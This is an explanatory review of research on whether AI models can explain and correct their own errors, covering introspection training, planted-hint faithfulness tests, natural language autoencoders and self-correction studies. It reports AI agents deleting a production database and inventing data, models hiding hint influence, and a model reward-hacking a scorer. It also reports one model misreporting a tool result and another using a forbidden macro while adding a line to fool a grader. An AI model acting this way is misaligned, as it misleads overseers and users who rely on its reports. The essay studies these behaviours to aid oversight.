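This kind of training can make its own labels out of date, because it also changes the behaviour they describe. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the training label is "my answer would change to B". Partway through training, the model starts to answer B in both cases, and the label is no longer correct. A model that had only memorised its labels would still repeat it, while a model that reported its current behaviour would report that its answer wouldn't change.

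Guo and colleagues kept the old labels and added a penalty for drifting away from the original behaviour. The quantity to minimise was

−log p(label | question) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers),

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some drift remained. When an old label and the model's current behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation sided with its current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on the Reddit task and 63% on the refusal task. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty the behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

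The researchers tested whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original model on the changed model's answers and explanations. On the hint task, the copy explained the changed model correctly in 78.5% of cases, while the changed model explained itself correctly in about 88%.

The model's explanations also continued to match its behaviour after other training changed that behaviour. In one experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions that no earlier training could have covered. It received no explanations for these answers, but it correctly said how removing a hint would change its answer in 90.5% of cases. A developer might therefore be able to write one set of explanations and keep using it as the model changes.

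The conditions for coupling are less certain. Guo and colleagues think the labels have to stay close to the model's current behaviour. When they corrupted some labels, coupling appeared only if about 70% were still correct. But labels from a Llama model also produced coupling, although they matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples at the start. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that varying the learning rate gave further evidence against their account.

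One of their experiments tested whether the explanations are grounded. They copied activations from a run on one question into a run on another, one layer and one text position at a time. The places where this shifted the answer were mostly the places where it also shifted the explanation (correlation 0.89), so the answer and explanation seem to rely on much of the same computation. Some overlap would occur anyway because both start from the same question, and the correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The difference between the two models is therefore better evidence of grounding than the 0.89 alone.

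For an agent like PocketOS's, the method has two drawbacks. The person asking has to name the feature, as in "Would you have sent the command if the label hadn't read 'staging'?" Crane would have needed a good idea of the cause to ask that. The training also needs many cases where removing the feature changes the behaviour and many where it doesn't. Guo and colleagues explain that if a model nearly always refuses harmful requests, it learns to say that nothing would change. An error as rare as deleting a production database could cause the same problem.

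### Naming habits learned in training

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, let the person ask a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a different habit into each. One copy introduced errors when asked to correct spelling, and another always chose the cheapest house. They then trained a single adapter that, when attached to any copy, would make it describe its own habit. The copies share the adapter, receive the same general questions and differ only in their own weights, so the adapter can't simply store the answers. A second stage of training made the adapter favor accurate descriptions over invented ones.

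They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden bad habits and were trained not to admit them. An investigating agent included the right habit among its ten guesses 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, a modest lead. A harder case was a model that had learned to exploit dozens of biases in the program that scored it. It admitted to 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. It never mentioned that they all served to get a high score, so a developer would have had a partial list of the behaviours without the reason for them.

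False alarms are common. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. The two models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, but comparable models that weren't sandbagging also did so in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, a single such response would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%.

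The adapter does support the view's central claim that the information is already in the model. On a smaller model, a minimal adapter confined to one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. A change this small is unlikely to have taught the model much about itself, and Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mainly draws out an ability the model already had. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, in which the model has privileged access to information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data would lack.

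The method works better on newly added habits. For two AuditBench habits, the adapter described the habit correctly in 22% and 26% of responses when the researchers added it after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when it was there from the start. This matters because a coding agent's tendency to guess may well come from its original training. Even a correct report, such as "I tend to use credentials without checking their scope", would help Crane decide what to let an agent do next but wouldn't show whether that habit caused this particular deletion.

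### Teaching the user about the model

The other half of the view is that the agent should model the user. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a conversation in which the model helps a person understand it, much as a good teacher explains things. Interpretability research usually examines a network's internals instead. Their "agentic interpretability" has three properties. The model takes the initiative, for instance by clarifying something the user hasn't asked about. The conversation runs over several turns. Finally, the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user builds a better picture of the model, which they call a mutual mental model.

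The model may simply remember that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or it may keep an explicit map of what the user understands. Without some picture of the user, they argue, a model has to guess what to explain or explain everything. Model reconciliation needs the user's model in advance, whereas here the agent learns it from the conversation. An agent that worked this way might have asked Crane what he thought had happened to his backups before listing the rules it had broken.

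This is a proposal with hypothetical examples, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues worry about how to test it. They describe the human as "entangled" in the loop because the user's replies are part of the method. If two users respond differently to the first explanation, they get different second explanations, and a researcher can't replay either conversation with another method to see which works better. Researchers also can't measure a mental model directly.

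They suggest measuring its effects instead. One test is whether the user can predict what the model will do with a new input, and another is whether the user can now get the model to behave as intended. The second is weaker evidence of understanding because, as they concede, other methods might improve the model just as much. Language models could stand in for users during development, which would be cheap and fast, though a simulated user may understand an explanation that would confuse a real user.

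The proposal also assumes a cooperative model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues recommend inspecting the internals when a model may be deceptive, and they warn that a model's representation of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. They suggest testing a possibly deceptive model with "open-model surgery", in which researchers would alter its activations during the conversation, ask it to explain the effects, and compare its explanation with what they had done.

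A reader asked the proposal's developers how the model would get a good model of itself. They pointed to cognitive science research on how colleagues, or teachers and students, come to understand one another. The reader noted that this was a different question, because a teacher who understands the student perfectly still has to know the subject. The paper says that "models do not know why they behave as they do", and suggests that user and model could find out together, with the user posing hypothetical inputs and the model saying how it would respond. To do this, the model must be able to predict its own answers. Guo and colleagues trained a model to do so, but only for cues the researchers had chosen in advance and with no user in the conversation.

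## Third view: test the agent's account from outside

Supporters of the third view treat an agent's explanation of its error like any other output. Training rewards a model for text that reads well, including explanations, so a convincing explanation may show only that the model has learned to sound convincing. Supporters therefore want to test any explanation without relying on the agent's word, even one that the agent drew from a developer's self-model or learned to give in confession training.

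*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 that meets this standard. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A diagram of its internal computation suggested that it had first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". To check, they suppressed the internal feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This check could have exposed a mistake in the diagram without anyone asking the model how it had reached "Austin". But such diagrams take a great deal of work for each prompt. It is easier to change the model's input and see how its answer changes.

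### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

In a planted-hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches from, say, B to C, the cue counts as a reason for the new answer, as in self-explanation training. The researcher then reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before answering. If this reasoning argues for C on the merits and never mentions the professor, it is unfaithful. The model's score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue, whether or not those answers are correct.

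*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models often follow such cues without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. After reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

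Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low scores are not inevitable. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever someone suggests. This matters when people question an agent after an accident, because they often name the cause they suspect.

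Young also searched for words that acknowledge the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only about 28.6% of their final answers. He concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap may partly reflect length, since longer text has more room to mention the hint. Whatever the cause, a user who reads only the final answer usually won't see the hint acknowledged. The thinking isn't a complete record either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments in which models' activations suggested that they had settled on an answer early, even though they went on writing reasons.

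Small differences between models mean little in these tests. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The test also works only on models that fall for hints, and newer models do so less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company reported having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Like self-explanation training, the test also requires someone to name the cause in advance.

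### Using explanations to predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations without planting anything. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first would judge a similar patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once after reading it. If the explanation describes how the first model decides, the second guess should be right more often. Researchers call this property of an explanation simulatability.

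The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor improves from 70% to 80%, for example, it has gained 10 of the 30 points available, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, by 11% to 37%. This is the strongest evidence against dismissing self-explanations altogether. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar before-and-after test with human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues count its results as positive too.

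Most of the benefit, however, doesn't require the model to have examined itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%, depending on the model family. A capable outsider's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own, which is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's findings about shoppers. The small remaining advantage might come from self-knowledge.

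Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though the numbers were still equal. The first explanation is reasonable, and a reader could not have told from its wording that it was misleading.

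These were yes-or-no judgements on tidy descriptions, and the models had no obvious reason to hide anything. A user like Crane also can't tell from an average gain whether the explanation he is reading is one of the misleading ones.

### Six models explain the same mistake

Explanations of errors are a harder case, because the model writes them after learning that it was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared what six models said about such an error with how they behaved in other sessions. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to an exam question about happiness. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote the most casual one, which mentioned hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the right labels and asked the model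 what had led it to its choices.

DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. But it matched 23% of the answers correctly when it saw them without any background, the lowest score of the six models and below the 33% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was 88%, the highest of the six. Claude Fable 5, which matched 94% correctly, mentioned stereotypes in 18 of 96 explanations.

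That comparison is not quite fair, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to acknowledge. GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 are better comparisons because they did almost as badly as DeepSeek V4, at 25% and 35%. They mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 and 5 of 113 explanations. So a user could infer little about how well a model judged from an insightful-sounding explanation.

Lee goes further and suggests reading such explanations as plausible text rather than a report of the process behind the judgement. The study doesn't establish that. DeepSeek V4 assigned the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, as a model that equates formality with age would, so "I stereotyped" may well be true, although, as with the PocketOS confession, an explanation can be true without being grounded.

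The study is also very small, with three texts on one topic in one language. Lee counted words and didn't check whether each mention of stereotypes was self-criticism. Each session started afresh, so the study can't show whether a model would repeat a mistake it had just diagnosed.

### Running the experiment instead of asking

We could test whether formality misled the model by rewriting the teenager's answer in casual language and asking again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automates this kind of experiment. Its investigating agent picks out an odd response, proposes causes, edits the prompt to remove each one in turn, and samples new responses to see whether the behaviour persists.

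For example, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong range for `randomNum(10, 2)` in 26 of 30 responses. The function, defined as `randomNum(max, min)`, multiplies a random number by its first argument and adds the second, so this call returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the arguments `a` and `b`, Gemma gave a wrong range in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled it. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The investigation attributed the error to a system prompt that demanded "NO other text" in the response, because without that rule the model pointed out that the file was missing.

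An investigation costs about $1–2. A developer with the PocketOS transcript and a harmless copy of the environment could run a similar one without relying on the agent's confession. They could add Railway's documentation or rename the volume, then count how often the agent still sent the deletion command.

Rare errors would need many more runs. If an agent deletes the volume in 1 run out of 100, about three in four samples of 30 runs will contain no deletion, and the developer will learn nothing about the cause from those samples. Editing the input also shows only which part of it mattered, not how the model used it.

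### Turning activations into text

Another way to avoid asking the model is to read its activations. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes them in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h, the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces another list of numbers, ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

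This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised it for drifting from that style.

The reported score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions recover. A system that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

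In one of their examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent, to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence one another, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive.

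In a second example, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions forbade and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its code. The NLA described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's own output didn't mention a grader.

### What a good reconstruction proves

Anthropic's introduction to the method calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. Someone who asks for "the blue folder" will get the right one even if it is green, as long as it is the only folder on the desk. Similarly, an explanation can lead the reconstructor to the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does in the model.

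*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's work on a closely related system as early evidence for this. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But the system did worse at classifying the same activations than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

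*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It followed NLAs for a small model, Qwen3-8B, through training. Every score rose at first. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to name a plausible technique behind a maths answer or to reveal the period of a piece of old prose. The paper suggests that the verbalizer drops information useful to an auditor when other details improve reconstruction more.

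A good reconstruction shows that the description carries real information about the activation, since the description is the reconstructor's only input. That information also seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two copies probably aren't using a hidden code. But a false description would earn the same reward as a true one if both led the reconstructor to the same activation.

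### When the outside reader invents

A verbalizer is itself a language model and often makes things up, which is the obvious objection to the third view. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the NLA's claims about the general topic of a text were right about 64% of the time, but its claims about specific details were right only 24% of the time. Given a passage on Korean royal history, for instance, it named a chronicle that the passage hadn't mentioned.

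*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against a more basic suspicion, that the verbalizer merely paraphrases the nearby text without using the model's activations. The test used three versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. All three processed identical text, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so the difference must have come from the activations.

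That doesn't make any particular sentence true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not claims about the model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words. They also confirm important findings by other means. When an NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to say "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such interventions connect an internal state to the output, but doubt that this shows what the state is, since a belief, an instruction and a simple leaning towards one answer could all respond in the same way.

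At the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones, which reduced the inventions. When they did this throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

They also tried NLAs on a problem much like Replit's. Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact or a status with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. In some of these, the NLA's text included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the record as fake. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare NLAs. Still, a reliable version of this test could have shown Lemkin whether his agent had noticed that it was inventing data.

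NLAs are much weaker at identifying causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA didn't improve its predictions, and neither did access to two other tools that read activations. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit removed and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* may partly explain this. By its definitions, a monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only when the activations contain information that the input doesn't, such as a secret from training. An NLA might have shown that the PocketOS agent thought the volume was part of staging, but someone would still have to change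 the label and rerun the agent to learn whether the label caused that belief.

### Reading the model's picture of its user

The same methods can show what a model assumes about its user. TalkTuner, a research dashboard from 2024, used probes to display a chatbot's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change a guess and see how the chatbot's answers changed. Each probe covers one trait the designers chose in advance, whereas an NLA can describe assumptions nobody thought to look for.

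Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found one while investigating early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions showed the model wrongly treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. In the example they examined, the user had mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". These descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language.

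Reading a small model's activations can reveal more than asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B estimate a blogger's age group, or the native language of someone writing in English. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the person's text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen did either way, so for strong models the NLA has less to add on traits like these.

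A dashboard can accurately show a model's picture of the user even when that picture is wrong. When Lee asked for the 17-year-old's age without offering options, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never came within three years of it. A perfect dashboard would have shown the wrong age, which could still be useful because the user could correct it.

You also can't infer much about what a user thinks happened from their age and native language. For an agent explaining an accident, the useful entries would be "he thinks the backups are gone" or "he thinks I know how rollback works". These experiments didn't test whether a model represents such beliefs, or whether an outside reader could find them.

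## Can a model notice an error it has just made?

Suppose a language model answers a trivia question with the answer it rates most probable. If it then checks that answer against the same probabilities, the answer will rank above every alternative, because that is how the model chose it. The check can show that the model was unsure, since even the most probable answer may have a low probability, but it can't show that another answer would have been better. It therefore isn't obvious how a model could catch its own mistake without outside help.

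Decision neuroscience has two accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, one signal both selects a response and determines how confident the person is in it. In a second-order account, confidence comes from separately evaluating the finished response. This evaluation uses partly different information and can disagree with the choice. For example, a person asked to name the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" because it comes to mind first, then recognise on hearing it that it is wrong.

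### A thousand trivia questions

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models have a second-order signal of this kind. It takes the distinction from a 2017 paper by Fleming and Daw. Daw also worked on the new study, which came mostly from Google DeepMind. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, and the test used 7,227 trivia questions.

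The model first gave a short answer without reasoning and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It always output its most probable token, so random sampling couldn't explain a better second answer. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, without having given it any feedback, they asked what it now believed the right answer was.

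The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. For 1,000 questions, these rates give the following results.

| | Model confirms | Model flags as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |

Users should take this model's flags seriously, because 78 of the 93 answers it flags are wrong. A confirmation is much less informative, because 167 of the 907 answers it confirms (18%) are also wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers. Hearing "I've checked, and it's correct" should therefore make a user only slightly more confident.

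The model replaced 97% of the errors it had flagged and 27% of those it had confirmed, or about 121 of the 245. Roughly a third of the replacements were right. It also changed a few right answers to wrong ones, so the net gain was 37 right answers. In most of the cases where the model noticed an error, it still didn't produce the right answer. Saying "I think this is wrong, but I don't know what is right" would have served a user better in those cases than a second guess.

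### What the model has worked out before anyone asks

Kumaran and colleagues first checked whether the yes-or-no verdict only repeated the original probabilities. They used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Among the wrong answers, the answer's probability predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while the model's stated confidence reached 0.74. The verdict therefore depended on something else, as a second-order account requires. But stated confidence was no better than the probabilities at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76.

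The researchers then looked for this evaluation inside the network. In the checking prompt, a line break comes after the answer and before the request to check. A linear probe on Gemma's activations at that line break predicted the coming verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best prediction from the answer's probability, the stated confidence and the answer's actual correctness. Among wrong answers the gap was wider, at 0.958 against 0.715. Gemma had largely determined its verdict before reading the request to check, and its stated confidence had expressed only part of that evaluation.

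The probe predicts Gemma's verdict, so for the 167 errors that Gemma confirmed, it mostly predicts a confirmation. This isn't evidence that Gemma internally recognised those errors. The 856 wrong answers that Gemma replaced are better evidence that the model contains information its output doesn't show. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which replacements would be right, and all the outward signals together scored 0.475. The probe method scored 0.614, which is above chance but too weak to rely on.

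A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's activations affected its verdicts. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the input numbers for the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information about which answer the model was checking. d′, a measure of how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no separation. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the loss, but restoring the next position recovered nothing, even though probes could read the verdict there too.

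So the evaluation at the line break can determine the verdict by itself. But the last token of the answer carries much the same evaluation, so the verdicts hardly changed when the researchers blanked out the line break in an otherwise normal run. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern.

### Why a second look can make things worse

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether a model can notice its own errors. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models estimate how likely an answer was to be true and how likely the models were to know the answer to a question. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer with no outside signal that the answer was wrong. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Huang's group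 found that asking a model to review its reasoning didn't fix the reasoning and could even lower the model's accuracy. In later studies, prompts like "Are you sure? Think again" lowered accuracy, while some other prompts raised it.

The two findings are compatible. A model may have a fairly good idea of how reliable its answers are and still lose by revising them. Suppose a share *a* of its first answers are right, and that on review it fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

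(1 − a)f − as.

As a model gets more accurate, it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers that a review could make wrong. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), DeepSeek-Chat solved 470 of 500 school maths problems and fixed 5 of its 30 wrong solutions when asked to review them. If the same request made it change more than 5 of the 470 right answers, about 1%, to wrong ones, its overall accuracy would fall. Li asked it to review only the wrong solutions, so the study didn't measure how often that happens.

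Li goes further and concludes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction. DeepSeek fixed 17% of its errors, while GPT-3.5, which was much less accurate, fixed 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%). This evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both other rates, and three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The three models, all old by now, also classified their own errors as deep or shallow, although their ability to judge their errors was in doubt. The idea is still plausible, because a model that rarely slips in arithmetic will be left with the problems it misunderstands.

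The same experiment also showed that a model can fix an error without noticing it. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, while GPT-3.5 identified 82%, yet the two models fixed similar shares of their wrong solutions. Haiku presumably solved some problems again from scratch and happened to get them right. An agent that fixes its work this way can't tell the user that anything was wrong.

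### Errors in its own words and in someone else's

Models often miss an error in their own text that they would catch elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by putting the same error in two places. To the question "What is 1 + 1?", for instance, the statement "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The blind spot is

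1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own reply than for the same errors in a user's message. At that average, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message recovers from only about 28 of them in its own reply. The model has the knowledge to correct these errors, because it corrects them when the user makes them.

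Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train models as assistants. These are mostly polished answers, and the typical one contains no "wait" or "hmm" where a writer changes course. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples, most of which contained self-corrections, cut it by 76%.

Nobody asked the models in that test to check anything, so a model could just end its turn. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, by contrast, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's private reasoning and told the agent to audit its work. In some versions, they also added an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected the claim in none of 30 maths tasks when the claim appeared only in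 its own reasoning, but in 26 of 30 when the claim also appeared in its memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%.

The labels themselves seem to matter. To test whether the copy helped just by drawing attention to the claim, the researchers repeated the claim inside the reasoning of one model, Qwen2.5 72B, and this made little difference. The size of the effect is less certain, since each setting had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had already let the error pass.

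However, relabelling barely changed the final answers. The models had often worked out the right value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. This is harmless in a maths test, but an agent's user may have read or acted on the earlier value, and a silent correction does little to change what they believe.

### When the maker and the checker share a mistake

Tests with planted errors also make the problem look easier than it is. A planted error needn't reflect a mistaken assumption in the model, but the model's own errors often do, and the same weights then check for them. Someone who wrongly thinks a meeting is on Tuesday will find nothing to correct in an invitation they wrote for Tuesday.

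Tsui also tested this on errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors were presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing errors to a user could help with those. For the remaining nine in ten or so, the model may lack the knowledge to catch the error, or may have it and fail to use it, and the test can't show which.

Kumaran and colleagues found a similar difference. On 1,929 questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers that GPT-4o had written, and 2% of absurd ones. The prompt called the plausible and absurd answers "the candidate's answer", so the label differed as well as the content. Gemma had also answered most of those questions correctly, while its own wrong answers came only from questions it had got wrong. It probably failed to detect its errors for the same reason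 it made them. The comparison doesn't show that Gemma favours an answer because it wrote it.

The Replit agent's false statement about rollback may have been a shared mistake of this sort. If so, the agent would have approved the statement however it was labeled, and only new evidence, such as the missing documentation or an attempted rollback, could have exposed the error.

### What reasoning models changed

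Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before they answer, and the training rewards them for recovering from mistakes. Tsui found that the blind spot in such models is small and sometimes negative, meaning they correct their own errors slightly more often than a user's. The cleanest comparison uses Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning. It recovered from 4.5% of the planted errors with reasoning off and 89% with reasoning on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised recovery to 79%, so the model already had much of the ability without reasoning.

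The improvement varies by model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every planted claim in a small check, and gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% without relabelling. Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning on, rejected only 53%, and its rejection rate rose by 30 points when the claim was presented as a memory. The errors in these tests were again planted. Longer reasoning lets a model try another approach to a problem, but it doesn't supply a fact the model has never seen.

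Another approach changes the form of the reasoning. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write one self-contained step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model identified its first bad step, went back to the point before it and continued from there. Across eight models and six sets of problems, this improved results by 20–40% over ordinary reasoning, though part of the gain came from writing in steps.

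In that experiment, though, an outside judge who knew the answers told the model when it was wrong and when to stop, so the model did not have to notice its own errors. With the same judge, the procedure gained less when the model used ordinary, unstructured reasoning, which is fair evidence that clear steps help a model find an error once it knows there is one. Samanta and colleagues claim less for models working without the judge, but they report that the method still brought a net gain, while some existing methods spoiled more answers than they fixed.

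None of these experiments on models' own errors included a model as recent as the one behind the PocketOS agent. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) did test frontier models, but on checking proofs rather than their own answers. Small open models missed flawed proofs more often than frontier models did, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but both groups raised false alarms at nearly the same rate. In some of the misses, the small model filled the gap in the proof with its own argument and passed the proof without mentioning the flaw, much like the silent corrections above.

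The researchers then searched for better prompts. With a set of 12, GPT-OSS-120B found the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, and so did the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. A low detection rate can therefore reflect the prompt as well as the model's ability. But the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same proofs, and using 12 prompts also gives a model 12 chances to report an error in a sound proof.

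### Whether a probe can find what the model misses

Many researchers have trained probes on a model's activations to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which could help developers find errors the model doesn't report. These probes often score well, but a probe can score well without finding any error the model missed. In the trivia example, Gemma's verdict agrees with the truth for 740 right answers and 78 wrong ones. A probe that had learned only to reproduce the verdict would classify 818 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but would miss all 167 wrong answers that Gemma had judged correct.

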